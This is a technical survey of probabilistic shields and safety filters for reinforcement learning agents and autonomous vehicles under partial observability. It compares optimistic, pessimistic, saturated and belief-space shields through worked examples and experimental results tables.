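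With a threshold of 0.2, the agent can take one hasty action but not two. The δ-shield compares the same two numbers in s₀ and s₁, 0.19 for the hasty action and 0.1 for the careful one. It therefore permits the hasty action in both states if δ is at most about 0.53 and in neither if δ is higher, so no value of δ permits exactly one hasty action.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make failure likely. They consider judging each action by the worst outcome that could follow it, but this could leave the agent with no permitted action.

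*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues for shields that consider only future risk, because shields that also count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. In its example, the threshold is 0.1, and at each of four steps the agent may take an action that fails with probability 0.1. If the agent has taken this action once and survived, a shield that counts past risks blocks the action from then on. A shield that considers only future risk permits it again, because the agent can still keep its future risk at 0.1.

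Ignoring past risk makes sense when measuring how much danger a surviving agent faces from now on. But an agent that takes the risky action at all four steps fails in 34% of missions, which breaks a designer's promise of at most 10%. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) draws the same distinction for robots between limiting risk at each moment and limiting it over a whole mission.

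The recent shields in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still consider only future risk, ignoring past risk to keep the computation manageable. For states where no action meets the threshold, both papers describe a fallback that permits the actions whose risk is close to the lowest available.

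### Two safe policies that a shield cannot both allow

A shield that remembers past risks would solve the example with the hasty actions. However, Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between zero and one, there are MDPs where no shield, even one with memory, can both always keep the agent within the threshold and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. Shields that do both exist for a threshold of zero.

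Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a fair coin sends the agent to state s₁ or s₂. In each state, one action is safe and the other is certain to fail. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fatal | safe | 0.5 |
| B | safe | fatal | 0.5 |
| C | fatal | fatal | 1 |

Policies A and B meet the threshold, so the shield should leave them unchanged. When an agent in s₁ proposes the fatal action, the shield receives the same history and proposal under A as under C, so it has to permit the action to avoid interfering with A. In s₂, it cannot distinguish B from C, so it has to permit the fatal action there as well. The shield therefore never interferes with C, which always fails.

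Adding a chance event before the coin flip extends the proof to other thresholds. For a threshold of 10%, the agent fails immediately with probability 0.05, finishes safely with probability 0.85 and reaches the coin flip with probability 0.1. If it fails with probability p after the flip, its total risk is 0.05 + 0.1p, which is at most 10% exactly when p ≤ 0.5.

If the threshold is zero, the risk must be zero in both states, so the shield can check each one separately. If the total risk may be as high as 0.5, the risk the shield can permit in s₁ depends on what the agent would have done in s₂. The shield never observes this, because each run visits only one of the two states.

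### Assumptions about the other branches

Since a shield sees only one path, it has to rely on some assumption about the agent's behavior on the others. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. Let V(s) be the lowest possible probability of failure from state s, and let Q(s, d) be the lowest possible probability once the agent has made choice d there. The shield adds up the extra risk along the path:

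Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ))

Here Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the path up to step k. The shield permits a choice if the sum is at most the threshold minus V(s₀), the risk the agent cannot avoid.

In the example with the hasty actions, this budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A hasty action in s₀ uses 0.09. A second one in s₁ would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. In the coin-flip example, the fatal action in either state uses 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, exactly the budget, so the shield permits both and therefore allows policy C. An optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it guarantees only that the choices it permits on any single path are consistent with some safe policy.

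The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on all other paths. It adds up how much the agent has reduced the worst possible risk and permits a risky action only once the total reduction is large enough to guarantee that the risk stays within the threshold. In the first example, the worst possible risk is 0.271, so the agent must reduce it by 0.071. A careful action in s₀ reduces it by 0.081, after which the shield permits a hasty one in s₁. A hasty action in s₀ doesn't reduce it at all, so the shield blocks that action, even though the agent could have been careful in s₁.

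In the coin-flip example, the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both states, so it interferes with A and B. It always keeps the total risk within the threshold. It interferes only if the agent's choices so far are also consistent with an unsafe policy, which is a weak guarantee of permissiveness.

A saturated shield lies between these two. It is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. For the coin flip, one saturated shield permits the fatal action only in s₁, and another permits it only in s₂. Others let the agent choose it with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂, which keeps the total probability of failure to at most 0.5. As with the gate and the press, there are several maximal solutions. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but have no general algorithm for computing one in full.

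### Building a shield from an agent's behavior

Instead, their offline method starts from the zero-risk shield and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, it calculates the risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield would allow if it also permitted this choice. It permits the choice only if that risk stays within the threshold. The shield is safe at every stage and approaches a saturated shield as the log grows. The order of the log matters because an early permission may leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one later.

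The online method does the same while the agent is running. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. After the episode, the program checks whether it can safely permit that choice from then on.

Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe, even though each version would be safe on its own. Once the coin has sent the agent to s₁ or s₂, the program could permit the fatal action in that state, since the current shield still blocks it in the other. The agent could then take the fatal action in whichever state it reached. Updating only between episodes prevents this, because the permissions for both states are fixed before the coin lands.

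*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes a different approach. Its authors, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), have the agent divide the risk in advance. Every state carries a risk level q, which is the threshold at the start. Along with each action, the agent assigns a level q(s′) to every state s′ that could follow. None of these levels may be below the lowest achievable risk in that state, and their average must not exceed the current level:

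Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q

Before the coin flip, the agent could assign 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the threshold and that the best policy within it remains available, provided the program has the exact values of the lowest achievable risks. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because here the shield also receives part of the agent's plan for states it may never visit.

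However, the agent has more to learn. In two tasks where it had to get past lava with at most a 1% risk of falling in, it learned much more slowly than an agent without a shield. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget for agents that learn without a model. ProSh has to estimate the lowest achievable cost, so the agent may exceed its budget by an amount that depends on the estimation error.

### How much the new shields permit

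Heck and colleagues tested their shields in the slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task where a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. They used three agents and three thresholds in each model. The table shows results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of actions the shield permitted. The additive δ-shield permits any action whose risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed amount.

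| Model and threshold | Failure without a shield | Zero-risk | Pessimistic | Additive δ-shield | Optimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.1%, 21% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 16.1%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Smaller drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 24.2%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
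| Larger drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 58.6%, 97% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold. In many others it acted like a zero-risk shield or like no shield. The original δ-shield never permitted a risky action, because every model had a policy with zero risk, so the condition became δ · val(a) ≤ 0, which excludes every action with nonzero risk.

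The pessimistic shields permitted essentially the same actions as the zero-risk shields. A likely reason is that a careful choice reduces the calculated risk of failure less when it is made on a less probable path. After several chance events, any one path is so improbable that a careful choice on it barely reduces the risk, while the shield still assumes the worst case on all the others.

The results for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated runs of 50 steps, while the researchers calculated the other results exactly. This difference in method probably explains why, in the power-management task, an optimistic shield that permitted nearly every action seems to reduce failures from 48% to 16%. The safety of the online and offline shields rests on proofs, not on these simulations.

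The online shields permitted almost as many actions as the offline ones, which were built from a million steps of each agent's behavior. The gain over the zero-risk shield depended on how predictably the agent acted. For an agent moving at random in the smaller drone grid, the offline shield permitted 72% of actions, no more than the zero-risk shield. Random agents seldom repeat a long history, so permissions tied to whole histories rarely apply again. A version that ignored history permitted 81% at the 20% threshold. In the larger drone grid, for the agent trained for reward, that version permitted no more actions than the zero-risk shield, while the offline shield permitted more than four times as many.

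### From states to beliefs

Heck and colleagues treat hidden states as a separate line of research, but their impossibility result also applies to POMDPs, because an MDP is a POMDP in which every state has its own observation.

Extending the shields themselves requires a further inference. A shield can treat the belief as a visible state. It needs the full belief because the support is enough only when the threshold is zero. The branches then include the possible results of each test as well as the possible movements. A POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs, but only finitely many are reachable from a given starting belief within a fixed number of steps.

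*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) allows a planner a fixed probability of failure. The planner arranges the histories it has explored in a tree and treats the tree as an MDP with a limit on risk. The paper also shows that an algorithm can underestimate risk if it stops searching too early. In its example, an earlier algorithm estimates a plan's risk at 1/4 instead of 3/4 because it has not yet explored a dangerous branch.

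### Paying for a dangerous test

Allowing a small probability of failure can let an agent gather information that a zero-risk shield would forbid. Suppose the agent at the two doors considers the trap equally likely to be on either side, and that listening always reveals the correct side. If the trap is on the left, listening sets it off with probability 1.2%, so the overall probability of failure is 0.6%. A zero-risk shield still permits only waiting. With a threshold of 1%, the agent can listen and then leave through the safe door, and it gets out in 99.4% of runs.

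Suppose the safe door leads to a second room with two more doors and an independent trap. Listening in both rooms fails with probability 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, which exceeds the threshold. The agent therefore can no longer listen in the second room in every run, even though it knows as little there as it did in the first and the test is just as useful. A shield that checked each test separately against the 1% threshold would permit listening in every room, and after 100 rooms the agent would have failed with probability 45%.

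The optimistic shield makes a mistake here too. Each reading in the first room occurs in about half of all runs, so on either path the second test adds only about 0.3% to the sum, for a total of 0.9%. The shield therefore permits the second test after either reading, but an agent that runs it whichever reading it gets exceeds the threshold.

A saturated shield could follow a rule that permits the second test only if the first trap was on the right. This rule keeps the total probability of failure at 0.9%, even though the position of the first trap has nothing to do with the second room. The pessimistic shield blocks even the first test, because listening does not improve the worst case. An agent that knows where the trap is could still walk into it deliberately.

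If Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method were applied to beliefs, the agent could choose how to divide the risk allowance left after the first test. It could assign a risk level of 0.8% to one reading and zero to the other, and listen again only after the reading assigned 0.8%. Or it could assign about 0.4% to each and listen in the second room with probability two thirds. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021), which limits a vehicle's total probability of collision, notes that dividing risk unevenly over time can make a plan less conservative.

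Harmless but unreliable tests let the agent save some of its allowed risk for later. With the earlier test that is right 90% of the time, an agent that opens a door once one side leads by three readings can pass through seven rooms before its total risk exceeds 1%. If it waits for a lead of four, each door adds only 0.015% to the risk, and it can pass through 65 rooms.

A shield with a risk budget still does not make the agent take these extra readings or save any of the budget for them. If the agent uses 0.5% on a shortcut before it reaches the doors, it has too little left for a test that uses 0.6% in every run. Jansen and colleagues suggest that accepting small risks early may help an agent explore and limit its risk in the long term. In the two rooms, this benefit depends on the agent using its budget for the test rather than for something that gives no information about the traps.

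## Shielding with a misclassifying sensor

The examples so far assumed that the designer knows how often a test is wrong. If a neural network classifies camera images, the designer has to estimate its error rates from a limited number of images labeled with the true state. Scarbro and Mangal's shield allows for uncertainty in these estimates by replacing each sensor probability with an interval of plausible values. It still assumes that the designer knows how actions change the state.

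### Building the shield

The construction starts from a shield for visible states. Let Ω(s) be the set of actions that this shield permits in state s. In belief b, the score of an action a is the probability that a is permitted in the true state:

φₐ(b) = Σ b(s), summed over all states s with a ∈ Ω(s)

If the designer knew the sensor's error rates exactly, each history would lead to one belief b, and the shield could permit action a whenever φₐ(b) is at least a threshold β.

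With estimated error rates, one history is compatible with many beliefs. For each state s and observation o, the designer counts how often the sensor reported o in s and computes a confidence interval for the probability O(o | s). The program then tracks a belief envelope, a set that contains every belief compatible with the history and the intervals. After each action and observation, it updates the envelope in four steps:

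1. Apply the known transition probabilities to every belief in the envelope.
2. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability that this state produces the observation, allowing every value in the interval.
3. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. Find the lowest and highest probability that each state can now have, and use these limits as the new envelope.

The shield permits an action only if the action's lowest score in the envelope is at least β. The limits in the fourth step simplify the exact set of beliefs, which can have exponentially many corners after a few updates. To find each limit, the program replaces the products in the second step with linear inequalities, which can only widen the envelope, and then solves a linear program.

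### How repeated readings release an action

In this version of the two-door example, listening is safe but unreliable. If the designer tests the sensor 50 times in each state and it is right 45 times in each, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in either state is about 78% to 97%.

In the worst case, the accuracy is 78% in both states, and each reading that points left multiplies the odds of a trap on the left by only 3.6 instead of nine. If the odds start even, the lowest probability of a trap on the left is 78% after one such reading, 93% after two and 98% after three. With β = 95%, the shield therefore permits the right-hand door after the third reading, whereas a shield based on belief supports would never permit it.

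If the designer had tested the sensor 500 times in each state and it had been right 450 times in each, the interval would be about 87% to 92%. Two agreeing readings would then be enough, as for a sensor known to be right 90% of the time. More testing beforehand can replace some information gathering during the run. A higher threshold requires more readings. With β = 99%, the agent needs four after the smaller test and three after the larger one.

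This calculation relies on the POMDP assumption that sensor errors are independent once the state is fixed. A camera facing into the sun may misclassify three images in a row for the same reason. Those images carry little more information than one, but the shield counts them as three independent readings and may allow the action too early. Wider intervals for single readings do not correct this.

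### Restriction from the envelope itself

The limits on each state's probability also lose information about how the probabilities vary together. Suppose an action is safe only in the first two of four states, and the history allows these two beliefs and mixtures of them:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Another belief | 30% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

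The action scores 90% under all of them. But the envelope records only that states 3 and 4 can each have up to 10% probability, so it also includes beliefs that give 10% to both, where the score is 80%. With β = 85%, the shield blocks the action, even though its score is above this threshold for every sensor model within the intervals.

Scarbro and Mangal estimated the effect in a taxiing task by comparing the envelope with a large sample of beliefs that the intervals allow. On average over actions, the lowest score in the envelope was about five percentage points below the lowest in the sample. The gap was about six points when the sampled error rates had to stay constant during a run. The envelope lets the error rates change at every step, which is unnecessarily pessimistic for a sensor whose error rates are unknown but constant.

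### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns a set C of safe states and a fixed number of steps H. In every state of C, any action that the visible-state shield permits must keep the agent in C for the next step with probability at least γ. Suppose the agent is certain to start in C and takes only actions that the belief shield permits. Scarbro and Mangal then prove that, with probability at least λ over the labelled data,

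P(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H

Here λ is a lower bound on the probability that every interval contains the true value. The proof covers finite models with known dynamics, so a continuous system needs a separate argument that its finite model is accurate enough.

The bound falls quickly as H grows. In the case studies γ is one, so a threshold β of 95% guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. To guarantee a 90% chance, β would have to be about 99.5%.

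λ is one minus the sum of the probabilities that each interval misses the true value. In the example with two doors, two 95% intervals give λ = 90%. The taxiing task has 16 states and 16 observations, so it has 256 sensor probabilities. For λ = 95%, each interval could miss with a probability of only about 0.02%. The experiments use a significance level of 5%. If that level applies to each interval separately, the miss probabilities add up to far more than one, and the calculation gives no useful value for λ.

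### The dark passage again

The guarantee holds only if every action comes from the shield, which matters for the dark passage. Entering still scores 100% under every belief, but at the fork, with even odds, each turn scores 50%. With β = 95%, the shield therefore permits the agent to enter but then doesn't permit it to turn either way.

If the agent has to turn anyway, it is caught half the time, while the formula would give a 90% chance of safety over two steps. This does not contradict the theorem, because the forced turn breaks its condition, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agent avoids the fork. A shield that checked for a permitted action in every belief that could follow would block the entrance.

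An agent that listens first avoids the problem. Once the lowest probability of a trap on the left is above 95%, the agent can enter and the shield will still permit a right turn at the fork. But the shield also permits entering without this information, so the agent has to know for itself to listen before the passage.

Scarbro and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that their safety theorem for visible states assumes the agent never reaches a "stuck" state, where the shield permits nothing. In their taxiing task, the visible-state shield permitted at least one action in every state. So whenever a run with the camera got stuck, each possible position had a permitted action, but no action was permitted in all of them, as at the fork. The simulated aircraft moves forward at every step, even while turning, so it cannot wait for a better image.

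### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield in four tasks. TaxiNet is the taxiing task and uses error rates from a real camera system. Obstacle and Refuel are modified versions of the grid worlds described earlier, and in CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A trained controller proposed each action, and if the shield blocked it, the program substituted a random permitted action. If no action was permitted, the run ended as stuck.

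The researchers compared the envelope with four other shields. One tracks a single belief based on the best estimates of the error rates. Another tracks 500 sampled beliefs, which may miss the worst case. A third uses only the current observation, and the fourth is Carr and colleagues' shield based on belief supports. For each shield, the table shows the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, at the threshold that gave the fewest failures. Each figure comes from 200 runs of 15 to 30 steps, with true error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

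| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5%, 21.5% | 5.5%, 80.5% | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5%, 26.5% | 8.5%, 86% | 0.5%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Single belief | 35.5%, 15.5% | 16%, 52.5% | 1.5%, 0% | 0%, 84% |
| Current observation | 8.5%, 91.5% | 1%, 99% | 1.5%, 0% | 0%, 97.5% |
| Belief support | 9%, 91% | 1%, 99% | 1.5%, 0% | too many supports |

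In TaxiNet, the support-based shield had no winning support, so it stopped nearly every run. Its zero-risk guarantee applies only to agents that start in a winning support, so the 9% of runs that failed do not contradict it. The envelope let 53% of runs finish safely because it could distinguish likely positions from unlikely ones. In CartPole, a single observation nearly identifies the state, and all the shields that could run did about equally well.

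The envelope was more cautious, but the single belief did better in TaxiNet when the researchers instead chose the threshold that let the most runs finish safely. With the single belief, 63% of runs finished safely, 36% failed and 1% got stuck. It also took about nine microseconds per decision, while the envelope took 83 milliseconds.

The most surprising result came from Refuel, where the rover could not observe whether its fuel was empty and had to infer this from its history. At a threshold of 50%, 97% of runs finished safely with the shield that ignored history, compared with 62% with the shield that used a single belief. The comparison did not include an unshielded controller, so the results do not show how often the controller would have been safe on its own or how much the more successful shield helped.

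The TaxiNet and Obstacle results also show that the guarantee is loose. At β = 95%, the formula gives a lower bound of 36% safe runs for TaxiNet and 28% for Obstacle, while 66% and 94% of runs avoided failure with the envelope. Many of these runs got stuck, however, and none of the four tasks has an action like scanning that could free the agent. The experiments therefore test how shields use the readings an agent receives, but not whether agents seek out better ones.

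On a simulated version of the taxiing task, Scarbro and Mangal also tested the 2025 shield, which works with sets of possible positions. When these sets had to contain the true position with 99.5% confidence, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95% confidence, no runs got stuck, but 75% failed. The envelope's lowest failure rate on this task was 32%, with 46% of runs stuck. The 2025 shield discards past observations and treats all positions in a set alike, so more readings do not help it.

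The two shields also need different data. The 2025 shield's confidence level holds only if the test images match the mix of positions the aircraft meets in use, and Scarbro and colleagues point out that the shield itself changes this mix. The newer shield estimates error rates separately for each position, so visiting some positions more often doesn't invalidate the estimates. A change in lighting could still make its intervals wrong.

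### Rules written by an expert

In an earlier and looser approach, an expert partly decides how much doubt is acceptable. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, adds such a shield to the planner POMCP. For the tiger problem, the expert writes a rule that the agent should open a door only if the probability that the door is safe is at least x, where x must exceed 90%. A solver then sets x to match as many of the planner's past decisions as possible, even if some of those were mistakes.

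The shield permits an action if the belief satisfies the rule or comes close to it. To measure closeness, the program uses the Hellinger distance, which runs from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions with no state in common:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σₛ √(p(s) q(s)))

The researchers accept a belief if it is less than 0.10 away from at least one of 1,000 sample beliefs that satisfy the rule. With two states, this tolerance means that a rule requiring 90% confidence can accept a belief of just over 80%, and one requiring certainty can accept a 2% doubt. The tolerance matters less in the tiger problem if the solver sets x near 97%, where the best policy opens a door. It then extends down to about 90%, so one reading that is right 85% of the time is still not enough.

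If no action passes the shield's check, the shield falls back on a default safe action, which in the tiger problem is listening. The agent therefore gathers information where another shield might leave it with no allowed action. This works only in problems that have a safe default action.

Mazzi and colleagues tested the shield by giving the planner a wrong setting that made it stop exploring alternatives too early. With the worst setting, the planner lost 4.2 points per run on average without the shield and earned 3.7 with it, as much as the best policy. Over 1,000 runs, the shield changed 647 decisions with this setting and none with the correct one.

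*Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) adds an explicit limit on risk. In one task, a robot that drives fast collides with probability 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed segment and 25% in a heavily obstructed segment. The expert sets the risk limit at 5%, and the solver produces a rule that permits driving fast if the segment is clear with probability at least 91%, or heavily obstructed with probability at most 1.1%.

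The researchers check the limit only for a belief that lies exactly on both thresholds. Because the rule joins its conditions with "or", a robot certain of light obstruction would satisfy the second condition and could drive fast at a risk of 11%. Such certainty is unlikely because the sensor reports obstacles in 79% of readings in lightly obstructed segments and 86% in heavily obstructed ones, so the two are hard to tell apart. A better sensor would make such certainty more likely, and the rule would then permit more dangerous driving.

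## A car and a pedestrian: safety filters that count on future learning

A car's sensors may show exactly where a person is without showing what the person will do next. The person's intention is then the hidden part of the state, and the car can learn about it only by watching the person move. Control engineers protect such a car with a safety filter, the counterpart of a shield for continuous controls such as steering and braking. The filter checks each control input that the car's planner proposes and replaces any that would be unsafe.

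A cautious filter guards against everything the pedestrian might do for as long as they are nearby. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is needlessly strict, because the car will soon know more about the pedestrian. Its method builds on earlier work on how quickly a robot can learn what someone intends.

### How long it takes to recognize an intention

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) predicts where a walking person could go by tracking the person's position and the robot's belief about the person's destination. A prediction that includes every possible movement covers so much space that the robot can hardly get anywhere, while one that relies on exact probabilities can be wrong with high confidence if the initial belief is wrong. As a compromise, the method keeps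 every action whose probability exceeds a threshold and treats them all as equally possible.

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to the learning process. It treats the robot's learning algorithm as a dynamical system whose state is the robot's current belief and whose inputs are the human actions it observes. Each action raises or lowers the belief by Bayes' rule. A separate algorithm can then search for the human actions that bring the belief to 90% confidence soonest, or that delay this longest.

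In one example, an autonomous car is about to turn left at an intersection while an oncoming driver may either go straight or turn. A contingency planner guards against both possibilities until a chosen branching time, then follows a plan that guards against only one. If it branches too early, the car may commit to a plan before the driver's intention is clear. Bajcsy and colleagues set the branching time to the longest the car could need to reach 90% confidence about the driver's goal. They assumed that the driver tries to hide the goal but takes only actions that someone with that goal would take with at least 27% probability. Without such a limit, the driver could abandon the goal just to mislead the car.

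The table gives averages over runs with different speeds and goals. A negative distance between the cars means that they overlapped.

| Planner | Initial belief | Distance left to the car's goal | Closest distance between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | uniform | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
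| Branches after 0.33 s | incorrect | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case learning time | correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at the worst-case learning time | uniform | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case learning time | incorrect | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

With the calculated branching time, the car got closer to its goal than when it guarded against both possibilities throughout, and came only slightly closer to the other car. That distance varied by almost a meter between runs, so a positive average does not rule out collisions in some of them.

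The same calculation can find the movements that make learning fast or slow. A person who wants a robot to recognize their destination quickly veers towards it early, while one who wants to hide it walks in a zigzag. The speed of learning also depends on the surroundings. In a simulated bookstore, a robot needed at least 0.9 seconds to determine that someone in the open area near the door was not heading for it. In a cramped corner, where every free path could also lead to the door, it needed up to 2.7 seconds.

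### Why it is too strict to treat uncertainty as permanent

The robot in these studies only watches, but Hu and colleagues consider a car whose movements influence a person's behavior. In their main example, someone crosses the road in front of the car, either on foot or on a Segway. In the model, a pedestrian can move up or down across the road at up to 2 m/s, while a Segway rider can only move down, at up to 8 m/s.

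Suppose the person is 12 meters above the car's path and the car needs three seconds to pass. A pedestrian could cover 6 meters in that time and a Segway rider 24, so a filter that guards against both has to stop the car from passing. If the person then walks a few steps up the road, they cannot be riding a Segway. But a robust filter guards against all hypotheses at all times, so it still allows for the person walking up like a pedestrian and then racing down like a Segway rider.

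Hu and colleagues describe such a filter as open-loop in its information, meaning that it considers how everyone might move but assumes the car will learn nothing from those movements. The same assumption can also make a filter unsafe. If a filter discards the Segway hypothesis because it is unlikely now, and plans as if it will stay unlikely, the car may be in an unsafe position when the person speeds up.

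### The value equation

The belief-space filter works with a joint state z = (x, b), where x contains the positions and speeds of the car and the person, and b is the car's belief about the person. Each hypothesis θ, such as "pedestrian", has a known set U_θ(x) of possible actions. The filter considers only actions that belong to a sufficiently likely hypothesis:

Û(z) = the union of U_θ(x) over all θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

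The designer chooses the threshold ε, which can differ between hypotheses. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the value equation in this form:

V(z) = min { g(x), max_u min_w V(F(z, u, w)) }

Here u is the car's control input and w is the person's action, which must lie in Û(z). The function F gives the next joint state, including the updated belief. The safety margin g(x) is negative if the car has hit the person or left the road.

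For each control input u, the inner minimum finds the person's action that leads to the worst next state. The maximum then picks the input whose worst result is best. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the present margin, because the safety of a run is measured by its smallest margin. V(z) is therefore the smallest margin the car will ever have if it acts as well as possible and the person acts as dangerously as Û allows.

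The joint states with V(z) ≥ 0 correspond to the winning region. The filter accepts the planner's input if the value of the next joint state is at least a chosen level δ, such as zero. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy, which takes the maximizing input. In the 2023 version, the car must also reach a target, as in a reach-avoid specification.

A robust filter uses the same equation with x in place of z and the set of all possible actions in place of Û(z). In the belief-space version, the person's action both moves the person and changes the belief, which determines which actions the filter considers possible next. If the person walks up the road, the probability of the Segway hypothesis drops below ε, and the analysis no longer includes a sudden dash at 8 m/s. The hypothesis returns if later movements make it likely again, and V already accounts for this.

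As the threshold ε approaches zero, the belief-space filter becomes the robust one, because no observation can remove a hypothesis from the belief support. The example updates its belief with normal distributions, which give every movement some probability under every hypothesis, just as a test that was right 90% of the time could never rule out a door. The threshold can also be too high. The full example has nine possible destinations, and if all are equally likely, each has a probability of about 11%, so a threshold of 20% would exclude them all.

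The guarantee assumes that the person's action lies in Û(z) at every moment, which Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. If this holds and V is exact, a car that starts with V(z) ≥ 0 stays safe. The true hypothesis may fall below the threshold, as long as another hypothesis covers what the person does. For example, the pedestrian hypothesis covers a Segway rider who moves down at 1 m/s, because a pedestrian could do the same.

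### Movements that draw out information

The car can influence what it learns, because the person reacts to it. In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider for the first 4.4 seconds, so the car could not tell which they were. The car then turned left. The person, whose policy was to cause a collision, moved up the road to stay in its way, which revealed that they were on foot. Since a pedestrian could not move back down the road quickly, the car turned right and passed safely in front of them.

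The shields in the earlier grid worlds allowed the agent to scan but did not favor scanning. Here the fallback policy chooses the input with the highest value, and an input can have a high value because it will force the person to reveal something. The policy therefore gathers information when this improves the worst case, without a separate reward for it.

Control theorists call this effect dual control, because one input both moves the system and reduces uncertainty about it. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) builds it into a planner for overtaking a human driver who may be distracted and may prefer either lane. In one run, the car overtook within six seconds. A planner that learned only passively stayed behind the driver for the full ten seconds, because it never learned that the driver would make room. The method optimizes average performance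 and penalizes collisions instead of ruling them out. The collision rate stayed below 15% even with the least cautious settings.

*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021), an earlier method from the same group, also made the planner less wasteful, but in a different way. It had the planner predict when the filter might override it, so that the planner could avoid those situations.

### Results with exact and learned filters

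Hu and colleagues solved the value equation on a fine grid for a simplified version of the road crossing with five state variables. In 1,000 runs, neither the robust policy nor the belief-space policy failed. The belief-space policy took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the robust policy. A policy based only on the most likely hypothesis was slightly faster, at 4.5 seconds, but failed in 11% of runs.

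The full version has 18 variables: five for the car, two for the person, two for the belief about the person's type and nine for the belief about their destination. Grid methods cannot handle more than about seven. The researchers therefore used neural networks, training a simulated car and a simulated adversary against each other with a version of the equation that discounts the future. The results are approximations without a safety guarantee. *MAGICS* (2024) presents a training method that provably converges, but only to a local equilibrium between the two sides.

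Hu reports 1,000 runs of the full version against an adversarial person. With the belief-space filter, 94.3% of runs were safe and 99.8% were completed. With a filter that ignored beliefs, 77.7% were safe and 37.6% were completed. These figures match results in the 2023 paper, where the learned policies drove the car themselves. A comparison of the two papers suggests that "completed" means only that the run did not time out after ten seconds, so collisions count as completed. The car got through safely and on time in 94.1% of runs with the belief-space policy and 15.4% with the robust policy, which ignored beliefs.

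The 2023 paper also tested other kinds of behavior. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage in which the car got through safely and on time. The contingency policy guards against all hypotheses that are currently likely and permanently discards the others.

| Person's behavior | Most likely hypothesis only | Contingency | Robust | Belief-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
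| Adversarial, obeys the inference hypothesis | 40.7%, 59.3% | 31.2%, 60.5% | 22.3%, 15.4% | 5.7%, 94.1% |
| Adversarial, may break it | 62.5%, 37.5% | 51.3%, 46.4% | 8.1%, 15.6% | 36.4%, 63.6% |
| Adversarial, ignores the car's belief | 5.2%, 94.8% | 1.5%, 97.7% | 7.4%, 18.8% | 1.0%, 98.5% |
| Walks to a destination, somewhat erratically | 10.3%, 89.7% | 6.0%, 85.5% | 5.2%, 45.5% | 0.5%, 99.3% |

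### Why the more permissive filter was also safer

In theory, a more permissive filter should not reduce failures here. An exact robust filter never fails from a state it classifies as safe, and in the five-variable version it had no failures. The learned robust filter failed in 7.4% of runs against the type of adversary it had trained with, and in 5.2% against people who were simply walking somewhere. These failures must come from errors in the learned policy or from starting positions where no input is safe against every hypothesis, so they are not evidence that guarding against more possibilities is itself dangerous.

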